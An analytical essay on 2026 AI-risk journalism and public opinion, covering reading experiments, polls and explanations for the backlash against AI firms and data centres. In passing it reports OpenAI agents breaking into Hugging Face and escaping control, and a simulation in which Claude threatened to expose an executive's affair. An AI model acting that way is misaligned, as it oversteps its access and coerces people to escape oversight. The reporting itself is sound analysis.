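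A reader replied beneath Lambert's post that the Hugging Face agents had escaped human control without any self-improvement, so the danger didn't depend on the theory Lambert doubts. That is a good answer on loss of control, but it doesn't explain how a break-in would lead to extinction. Lambert's fear about polarisation is plausible, though he wrote too soon to have evidence for it. It also somewhat undermines his own proposal, because the disasters he wants to discuss had received little public attention until a more extreme warning drew people in.

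### How editors defended the story

Axios acknowledged the main objection when it told readers that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". It published them anyway because its editors thought members of Congress and officials should know what the creators of AI believed. The editors had also spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. This is a good reason to report that AI researchers are afraid, which is a fact about a powerful industry whether or not the fear is justified, but not to report that extinction is likely. A headline such as "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" accurately reports the fear, but a hurried reader may take it as news that extinction is likely.

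Readers who wanted help with the second point often didn't get it. Hugh Linehan, a columnist at *The Irish Times*, wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". Dave Winer, a software developer and an old friend of Jarvis, thought the reporters themselves knew too little. He complained in Scripting News (2026) that he heard only about fears, which weren't "even informed by what the tech can do", and he wanted more stories about what people could do with it.

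Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, said in its October broadcast *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* that Coxon's resignation had raised the pace of coverage and the audience's interest more than it had changed NPR's approach. The week after the story broke, he edited a basic conversation about why anyone feared for humanity, and tried to separate "what is hyperbole and what we should actually be concerned about". His team also looked at the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI were promising to admit. The evaluators told NPR that they got too little time with the models, and that their results did a poor job of predicting how a model would behave once people were using it. That report helped listeners judge Amodei's proposal in a way that estimates of the odds of extinction could not.

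The presenter, Joel Rose, told listeners that NPR had just accepted a grant from the Tarbell Center and asked Neely about it. Neely replied that funders had no say over stories and did not see them in advance. He also insisted that NPR should cover harms people were already experiencing, as well as "large, abstract, theoretical risks".

Neely named the Hugging Face break-in when asked which story he wished he had handled better. The details came out slowly and were hard to follow, and his team took several days to grasp how serious it was. NPR and other newsrooms responded more slowly to an AI system's actual escape than to one man's warning that an escape might happen.

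## What stories about AI risk do to the people who read them

Many of the arguments over the September coverage depended on guesses about readers. Bode thought that doomsday stories distract people from real harms, and Lambert feared that they would push opinion to the extremes. Researchers have tested the first idea by showing people such stories and asking what they think afterwards. They know less about the effects of reassuring stories. They also usually ask their questions on the same day, so their results are weak evidence of lasting effects.

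### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on the "distraction hypothesis", the idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

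Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how large its impact would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about the likelihood over ten years and the impact. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

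| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
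| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

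The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. The headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms. In the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of causing them, perhaps because a frightening story makes the whole technology seem more dangerous. In all four groups of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

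One result supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above 0.05. The third experiment did not reproduce this, and its published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may explain the gap. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas everyone in the third rated them all.

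The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms. This probably reflects the limits of the scale rather than a belief that human extinction would be no worse than biased software. Someone who gives job losses an eight can rate extinction at most two points higher.

The experiments also leave open whether long-term risks crowd present harms out of the news and the legislative agenda. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high score, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so present harms could get less attention even if people cared about them as much as before. Hoes allowed for this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she made a more careful claim than the article's title, saying that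 discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics also object to the anthropomorphic language of journalists and companies, which describes AI in human terms. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many headlines said that the machines had gone rogue, which Khlaaf thought was the wrong story. The usual word for a chatbot's false statements, "hallucination", may also suggest that the chatbot perceives things.

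Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether anthropomorphic wording affects readers. Between January and May 2026 they paid 900 Americans without a background in computer science $16.50 each to answer questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answer more questions. They dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815. These participants read more carefully than most news readers, so if wording had a large effect, it should have shown up.

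Four of the five groups read explanatory articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, such as the ones that suggest films on Netflix. Each set of articles came in two versions. The human-like version described AI systems as thinking, deciding and crafting things, while the plain version described people using the systems as tools or used verbs that suit a machine. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read about "the mechanisms behind them".

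The wording made almost no difference. People who read about language models became more positive about AI's effect on society by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they read. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, Hou and colleagues found Bayes factors above 3 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data were more than three times as probable if the wording made no difference than if it did. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

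Participants also read about accidents involving AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible they were. Human-like wording did not shift blame onto the AI (7.3 to 1 in favour of no effect) or away from the developer (6.4 to 1). This is only partial evidence against the worry that talk of rogue machines makes people blame companies less, because the articles that used this wording explained how the systems work and did not report an accident.

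### The effect of a packet of warnings

The 97 people in the fifth group read about AI's dangers. Their packet contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic article describing a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single reading could change anyone's views, and it did.

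| Average answer on a five-point scale | Danger packet, before and after | Change | Change in the four explanatory groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 to 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | 2.17 to 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 to 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The fall in the first row is the same as if four in ten readers had each moved down one step. The data are about 147,000 times more probable if the packet changed views on this question than if it did not. The packet seems to have had little or no effect on views about who is responsible for harms or whether AI will replace human workers.

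In the last row, people who had just read about catastrophe appear less worried about losing control because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. Beforehand, participants judged mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings. Hou and colleagues call the packet's effect on this question inconclusive because they compared the group only with its own earlier answers. A comparison with the other groups suggests that the warnings made people more afraid of losing control. By the same comparison, the packet reduced confidence in safety testing by about 0.5 points, not 0.32.

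### Whether good news works as well

Researchers have tested alarming messages about AI more thoroughly than reassuring ones. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about AI's benefits, but their article focuses on the headlines about extinction and gives no separate estimate of how the headlines about benefits changed opinion.

The explanatory articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment offer indirect evidence of how the public responds to information from companies about their products. The researchers chose the articles as neutral, but companies wrote several of them, including an OpenAI press release for a new model, a Cloudflare explainer and an Nvidia blog post. All four groups that read such articles came to see AI's effect on society as slightly more positive. The largest gain was about a third the size of the loss caused by the danger packet, and none of the gains was statistically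 significant after correction for the number of outcomes.

Psychologists would expect that imbalance. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on the adoption of AI, cites evidence that negative information affects people more strongly than positive information, and that negatively worded headlines attract more readers. But the comparison puts good news at a disadvantage, because an explanation of recommendation systems is a much weaker argument for AI than a report on extinction is against it. A fairer test would compare the warnings with something equally weighty, such as the story of a patient whose cancer an AI system had caught early.

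### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, the median estimate of existential risk among people at a Harvard book event rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models may be better placed to interpret human values because they learn from human writing.

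Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the discussion. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used each range's midpoint in their calculations.

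The median exaggerates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move. For example, if five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the median is 50%. If one person switches from 50% to 70%, the median rises to 70%, but the average rises only from 58% to 62%.

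The event had the most effect on newcomers.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. But the groups are small, and only two of the self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone whose mind the talk had just changed might well have decided that they had known less than they thought.

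The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so their answers can't be taken as the public's. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded, gave a median of 5%. Also before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll.

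Self-selection also affects how far the change would carry over to other people. Most of the public knows less about AI than this audience did, which might make them easier to persuade, but people with no interest in AI might not sit through the talk. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who left unconvinced may have been less likely to fill in the second. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have given a higher figure because they had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who hoped they would.

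### What the polls recorded in September 2026

Experiments can show that a text changes its readers' minds, but only polls that asked the same question before and after September can show whether that month's many stories changed public opinion in the country. Pew's long series does not help, because Pew Research Center (2026) did its latest interviews in the last week of June.

| Question | Before | After |
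| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI's effect on society is negative | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 34% (March) | 34% (September) |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the survey covered 1,277 adults, and if August's was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The three-point rise is therefore weak evidence that opinion moved. Ipsos also finished its interviews only twelve days after Coxon's post, while the story was still running, so the poll can't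 show how long any change lasted.

The two Quinnipiac University polls were six months apart, so they would not show a rise that came and went in the summer. But a large change of opinion caused by the warnings should still have been visible at the end of September. The question may also have been poorly suited to detecting such a change, because a person can become afraid of extinction and still expect AI to be useful at work.

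Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest misleading trends. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times reported that 64% had told AP-NORC the same. The lower figure doesn't show that a month of warnings about extinction calmed people down. The pollsters recruit respondents and word questions differently, and those differences can easily outweigh the effect of a news story.

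YouGov did find a large change in concern about extinction, but over a much longer period. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. In October, The Pulse of NH reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

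These figures give some support to Lambert's fear that the debate would polarise, since concern about extinction did not differ by ideology among Americans in 2023 but does now. They don't show that the September coverage caused the split. President Trump opposed a slowdown and called the warnings a "hoax", which gave conservatives a reason to doubt them regardless of the coverage. Conservatives also had not become much less worried, as they might have if the coverage had provoked a backlash.

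The polls, like the experiments, did not support the distraction hypothesis. After a month of headlines about the end of humanity, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. More people saw a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. Neither poll has an earlier figure for comparison, but people were clearly still concerned about present harms.

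Coverage may have changed how important people consider AI more than what they believe about it, as agenda-setting theory predicts. The importance they attach to it had plenty of room to grow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction named two other issues. A news story that only persuaded more people that AI was dangerous might not have changed how they voted.

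### Fading and repetition

The way people answer surveys may make a change of opinion look larger a few minutes after reading than it does later. Few people have a fixed estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people asked for an opinion form one from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Someone who has just read seven pages on rogue AI will mostly be thinking about rogue AI. Two weeks later, the same person may think first of the chatbot that helped with a tax form, without having rejected anything in the articles.

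But news readers see warnings repeatedly. Suppose a reader sees a text every week that lowers their opinion of AI by 0.40 points, as the danger packet did, and that a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades each week. Their opinion keeps falling until the amount that fades each week equals the amount the latest text adds.

| Share of the effect that fades each week | One text, four weeks later | One text a week, in the long run |
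| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.03 points | 0.80 points |
| 25% | 0.13 points | 1.60 points |
| 10% | 0.26 points | 4.00 points |

If half of a story's effect on a reader's opinion fades every week, almost none of it will remain after a month. But someone who reads a similar story every week would end up with a shift about twice as large as the experiment found. Small effects can build up in the same way, so Hou and colleagues do not rule out that human-like wording matters over years of exposure.

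The last row cannot be right, because 4 points is the full range of a five-point scale. Either the effect of a warning fades faster than 10% a week, or later warnings have less effect than the first. The Harvard results favour the second explanation, since people who had heard a great deal about the subject moved by 3 points on average and people who had heard a little moved by 12. Earlier coverage can also reduce the effect that experiments detect. By 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran theirs, even participants who read no headlines in the experiments had probably seen news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured only what five more headlines added.

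Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, and those already worried about AI may read the most about it. Heavy readers would then be more worried than others even if the articles had no effect on them.

Pew's national figures could fit either lasting or fading effects. Concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed high since. That year's news may have changed people's minds for good, or new stories may have kept renewing an effect that would otherwise have faded. Researchers could test this by paying several thousand people to let them filter the news on their phones for six months, removing stories about AI for a random half, and questioning everyone again well after the filter was gone.

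## Why the public distrusts the AI industry: the competing explanations

Executives, investors and critics offer four explanations for why Americans' concern about AI has stayed high. The industry may market itself badly, or its leaders may have frightened people with their own warnings. People may have lost trust in companies and governments long before chatbots arrived. Or they may understand AI well enough and object to its effects on their work, their bills and the balance of power. Companies will buy advertising if they accept the first explanation, but they will have to change what they do if they accept the last.

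### How opinion on data centres turned

Data centres are a good test case because opinion of them changed quickly while several pollsters were tracking it. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) starts earliest. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) cover only this year. The news outlet Heatmap also runs a poll series, which NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports up to May and TechRadar (2026) up to August.

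| Survey | Where people oppose a data centre | First result | In between | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research | In their local area | 26% (March 2025) | 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| NewsGhana and TechRadar (Heatmap) | Near their home | 42% (September 2025) | 51% (February 2026), 71% (May 2026) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | In their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | | 61% (June–July 2026) |
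| POLITICO | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | | 50% (October 2026) |

Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune, dated the turn to February and March 2026. Heatmap's figures roughly fit that date, since opposition rose 9 points in the five months before February and 20 points in the three months after. In Change Research's figures, much of the turn came earlier. Supporters led opponents by 25 points in March 2025 and trailed by about 40 in April 2026, and nearly two-thirds of that swing had happened by December 2025.

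The level of opposition also depends on the answers a poll offers. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup in early March that they opposed a data centre in their area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. Another 27% were in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), so almost everyone took a side. At about the same time, Annenberg found 49% opposed when people could also answer that they neither supported nor opposed one. A majority may therefore have leaned against data centres before most pollsters recorded majority opposition.

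### Poor marketing

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, blamed the industry's marketing after the November 2026 midterm elections. Companies "talk about all the negatives without talking the positives", he told Axios, according to TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*. Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth scholar who thinks technology leaders communicate badly, told Axios that the first company to understand corporate communication "is going to win". In April, Fortune journalist Nolan (2026) wrote that most people know AI can help them write emails, but far fewer know that scientists use it to look for drugs and diagnose rare diseases. She added that no drug created with AI had yet reached the market.

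Scholars who study public attitudes to science use the term "deficit model" for the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. If this view is right, people should like AI more after they learn more about it or hear a better case for it.

Graduating students booed when speakers promoted AI in May 2026. Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the Tavistock Group, told arts and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". Days later, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt told graduates at the University of Arizona that their fears about jobs were "rational", but praised what teams of AI agents could do for them. He added that anyone offered a seat on a rocket ship should not ask which seat, according to Thubron's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI-heavy graduation speech goes badly*. Big Technology's *AI's Public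 Relations Emergency* reports that graduates at Middle Tennessee State University also jeered at AI.

A defender of the marketing explanation can reply that these were bad speeches, and the rocket ship was a tactless image for people looking for a first job. But the same reply could be made about any message that fails. Testing the explanation requires deciding what good marketing looks like before seeing whether it succeeds.

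Many Americans already expect AI to help medicine, one of the benefits that companies most want to advertise, so an advertisement about cures would tell them little new. When an Annenberg survey asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). Yet more of the same people expected AI to harm the country overall than to help it.

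Evidence on people's experience with AI fits the deficit model better. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after adjustment for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. The causation may still run the other way, because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

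Heavy users of AI are 25 points less likely to expect harm from it than people who never use it. Even if using AI causes that whole difference, the share of Americans expecting harm would fall by only 2.5 points if 10% of the population went from never using AI to using it heavily. Almost anything else in the news could hide an effect that small. Falling opinion of AI during a period of rising use therefore doesn't refute the idea that familiarity helps, but it suggests that familiarity would help slowly.

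Opposition to data centres has grown as people have become more aware of them. The Rainey Center, an American advocacy group, calls education the most powerful tool for changing opinion, and tested a statement that data centres recycle water much as car washes do. But in its own polling, the share of voters who were "very aware" of data centres rose from 37% in February to 45% in May, the same months in which Heatmap recorded the 20-point rise in opposition. People can be aware of data centres without knowing the facts about them, so better information might still help a little. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, told POLITICO that a data centre usually "sounds fine" at first because it promises jobs, and then people find out about the water and power it uses.

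Executives have kept trying to improve the message. After the midterms, Greg Brockman of OpenAI compared data centres to the sugar beet factories of the past, and Dina Powell McCormick of Meta called the people who work in them heroes (Shultz 2026, *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*). Not all communications professionals think wording is the problem. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era* (Spin Class), written by a consultant with AI companies as clients, found that most of these clients were avoiding their critics' questions and waiting for the backlash to pass.

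### The leaders' own warnings

Other people in the industry think its leaders talked too much about danger. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued, on the *All-In* podcast and on X, that Dario Amodei's warnings had helped fuel the backlash, especially against data centres. He asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI spreads the blame more widely, faulting "doomers" and negative news coverage, according to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, Lehane told an interviewer that such ideas "do have consequences", Fortune (2026) reports.

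AI leaders have themselves made many alarming statements about the technology. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman has compared his work to the Manhattan Project, according to Platformer. The warning closest to most people's lives was about jobs. The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* reports that Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Big Technology thought it was hard to win people over with such warnings when they came from the people causing the problem, though it judged that AI's image problem "would be real enough with perfect comms".

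If warnings are the main cause, opinion should fall after the most prominent ones, and the people who have heard most about AI should be the most negative. Experiments give this explanation some support, since Hou and colleagues found that a packet of warnings lowered readers' opinion of AI. Evidence from outside the laboratory supports it less. Polls barely changed after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the most widely seen warning so far. Even before then, AI companies were worried that the public disliked AI and despised data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Annenberg found that how much people had heard about AI did not predict their outlook once the analysis controlled for how much they used it.

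Annenberg's survey also bears on Baker's claim about data centres. Between the spring and the summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose 12 points, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. If fear of AI had driven the opposition, the fear should have grown too. Change Research asked about data centres with and without the word "AI". Nationally, opposition was 55% with the word and 51% without it, and the wording made almost no difference to views on local construction.

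People's worries do not closely match the warnings either. Of Annenberg's 13 areas, Americans were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where those expecting harm outnumbered those expecting benefit by 63 points. The next largest gaps were 50 points for children's safety online and 46 for employment. The executives' best-known predictions concern jobs and extinction, not privacy or child safety.

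Warnings about jobs probably did more damage among the young. In its latest yearly comparison, Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Hopefulness fell by nine points to 18% (The Observer, 2026). Young people are also the most hostile to data centres. Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 opposed a local one, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over, and Heatmap's May poll found that 83% of voters aged 18 to 34 were opposed.

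Executives told young people that AI would take the jobs they were training for, but a graduate who sends out a hundred applications and hears nothing would suspect a problem even without those warnings. The polls cannot separate the effects of the warnings from those of the job market. They suggest that young people's anger has little to do with inexperience. Axios quoted a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who felt that she had to learn to use AI to compete for work, even if doing so conflicted with her ethics.

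### A crisis of trust

Amodei answered Baker on X on 15 August 2026, in a two-part post. He denied that his message had been too negative, saying he had given risks and benefits about equal space. In the second part, which Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people, he said, do not trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the causes went back decades and that AI was only the latest occasion for distrust, so he expected a cheerful advertising campaign to fail.

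The diagnosis is convenient for Amodei because it clears his own warnings of most of the blame. But he also admitted that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he argued, honesty about risk was "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring it (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). Ma also noted that Amodei had recently softened his prediction about jobs, calling AI a multiplier of output instead of a destroyer of work, and that Altman had similarly changed his tone as both companies prepared to sell shares. People who suspect executives of saying whatever suits them might well see the change as confirmation.

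Amodei (2026) conceded that AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, since the best models go to whoever has the most computing power. He argued that fair institutions can spread power out again, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do, and said that Anthropic designs its policy proposals to slow the leading companies and favour smaller rivals. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, replied that wealthy industries often persuade governments to write rules in their favour. His objection points to a wider problem of trust, because Amodei's remedy depends on institutions that many people also distrust.

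Polls suggest that distrust is broad. In February 2026 about six in ten Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, according to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* (2026). CNBC's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch* (2026) reports a survey of people aged 18 to 34 in which more than 75% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly, and around 70% said the same of Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei's candour about risk had not yet earned him the trust of most respondents, though some may hardly have known who he was.

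Amodei's account also explains why privacy and children's safety top the list of worries. Both are reminders of social media's record, and CNBC's report appeared the same week Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $17 billion over its apps. Boos were already growing at the University of Arizona while Schmidt admitted that the platforms his generation built had "degraded the public square", before he moved on to AI.

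The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026) includes two Marquette Law School polls of registered voters in Wisconsin. The share who thought that large data centres cost more than they are worth rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. It rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats, but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. Electricity bills don't depend on party, so politics probably played a part. E&E News reports that in an early 2026 POLITICO poll, views shifted noticeably when the questions connected data centres with President Trump. People seem to judge a project partly by who supports it. Republicans later turned against data centres too, and 63% of Trump voters opposed having one nearby in Heatmap's May poll.

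Decades-old distrust cannot by itself explain why concern about AI jumped in 2023, or why opposition to data centres rose so steeply afterwards. Big Technology points out that technology companies still polled better than politicians during last decade's quarrels over Facebook, Google and Amazon, whereas AI now polls below every major candidate. The old distrust can explain why people don't believe reassurances, but something newer must have prompted the anger.

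Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech's trust deficit* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that Americans used the industry's products for twenty years without trusting the companies. On this view, local planning decisions about data centres gave them their first chance to vote on the industry.

### Objections from people who understand enough

The last explanation is that people know what AI is and don't like what they expect from it. TechRadar replied to Schmidt that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini, and can appreciate them while staying unhappy about the rest. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told CNBC that many people have heard what the companies' chief executives predict for jobs and the economy and "don't want to see that vision roll out". She said treating this as a public relations problem would be "tremendously misguided". Platformer's *Why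 the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* argues that AI's side effects are growing faster than the industry can address them.

*AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) gives the fullest account. Sun wrote it in April, after two attacks on Altman's home in four days and a shooting at the door of an Indiana councillor who had approved a data centre. She defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", one that out-of-touch billionaires push on an unwilling public so they can lay off workers and watch everyone else. People who hold this view care less about whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless cars are safer than about the change AI represents.

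Data centres matter in this account because most people have no other control over AI. Sun's friends in the industry complain that a local ban only moves construction elsewhere. She thinks they are probably right, but that they overlook that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they can find. She also cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's distinction between technologies that enable new work and those that replace existing workers. Astronomers welcomed the telescope, while hand-loom weavers fought the power loom because it threatened their incomes. Sun expects the anger to last until some "grand bargain" shares out the gains, a point she repeated in a June interview that Qureshi (2026) summarised.

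Sun gives the warnings some weight. One of Senator Bernie Sanders's popular anti-AI videos is mostly clips of executives speaking, and she thinks that messages meant for investors and recruits sounded terrible to everyone else. The New Republic combines the two ideas more bluntly, arguing that AI harms American society and that the industry has spent years marketing it as harmful.

Karpf objected to Sun's term, partly because the man accused of the firebombing that prompted her essay appeared to have taken Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on extinction too seriously. That makes him a poor example of a worker resisting billionaires. Sun acknowledged that she did not know what motivated the attackers. The shooting in Indiana fits her account better, since whoever fired left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

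If this explanation is right, people will object to specific harms even when they like the product, and their opinion will depend on the terms offered. Annenberg's figures support the first prediction. Heavy users were far less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, yet 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. On the second prediction, Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026) reports that voters in a February poll favoured building data centres that run on clean energy by a margin of 25 points. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose the question, and opinion has hardened since, but the result suggests that many objections depended on the terms.

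Money is the most common complaint. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the prospect that companies will keep most of the gains (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*). People need no technical knowledge to object to companies keeping the gains. The complaint about energy bills is less well founded. Wholesale electricity prices have more than doubled in some neighbourhoods with data centres, but Bove writes that storms and utilities' own investments have probably raised bills more in most of the country.

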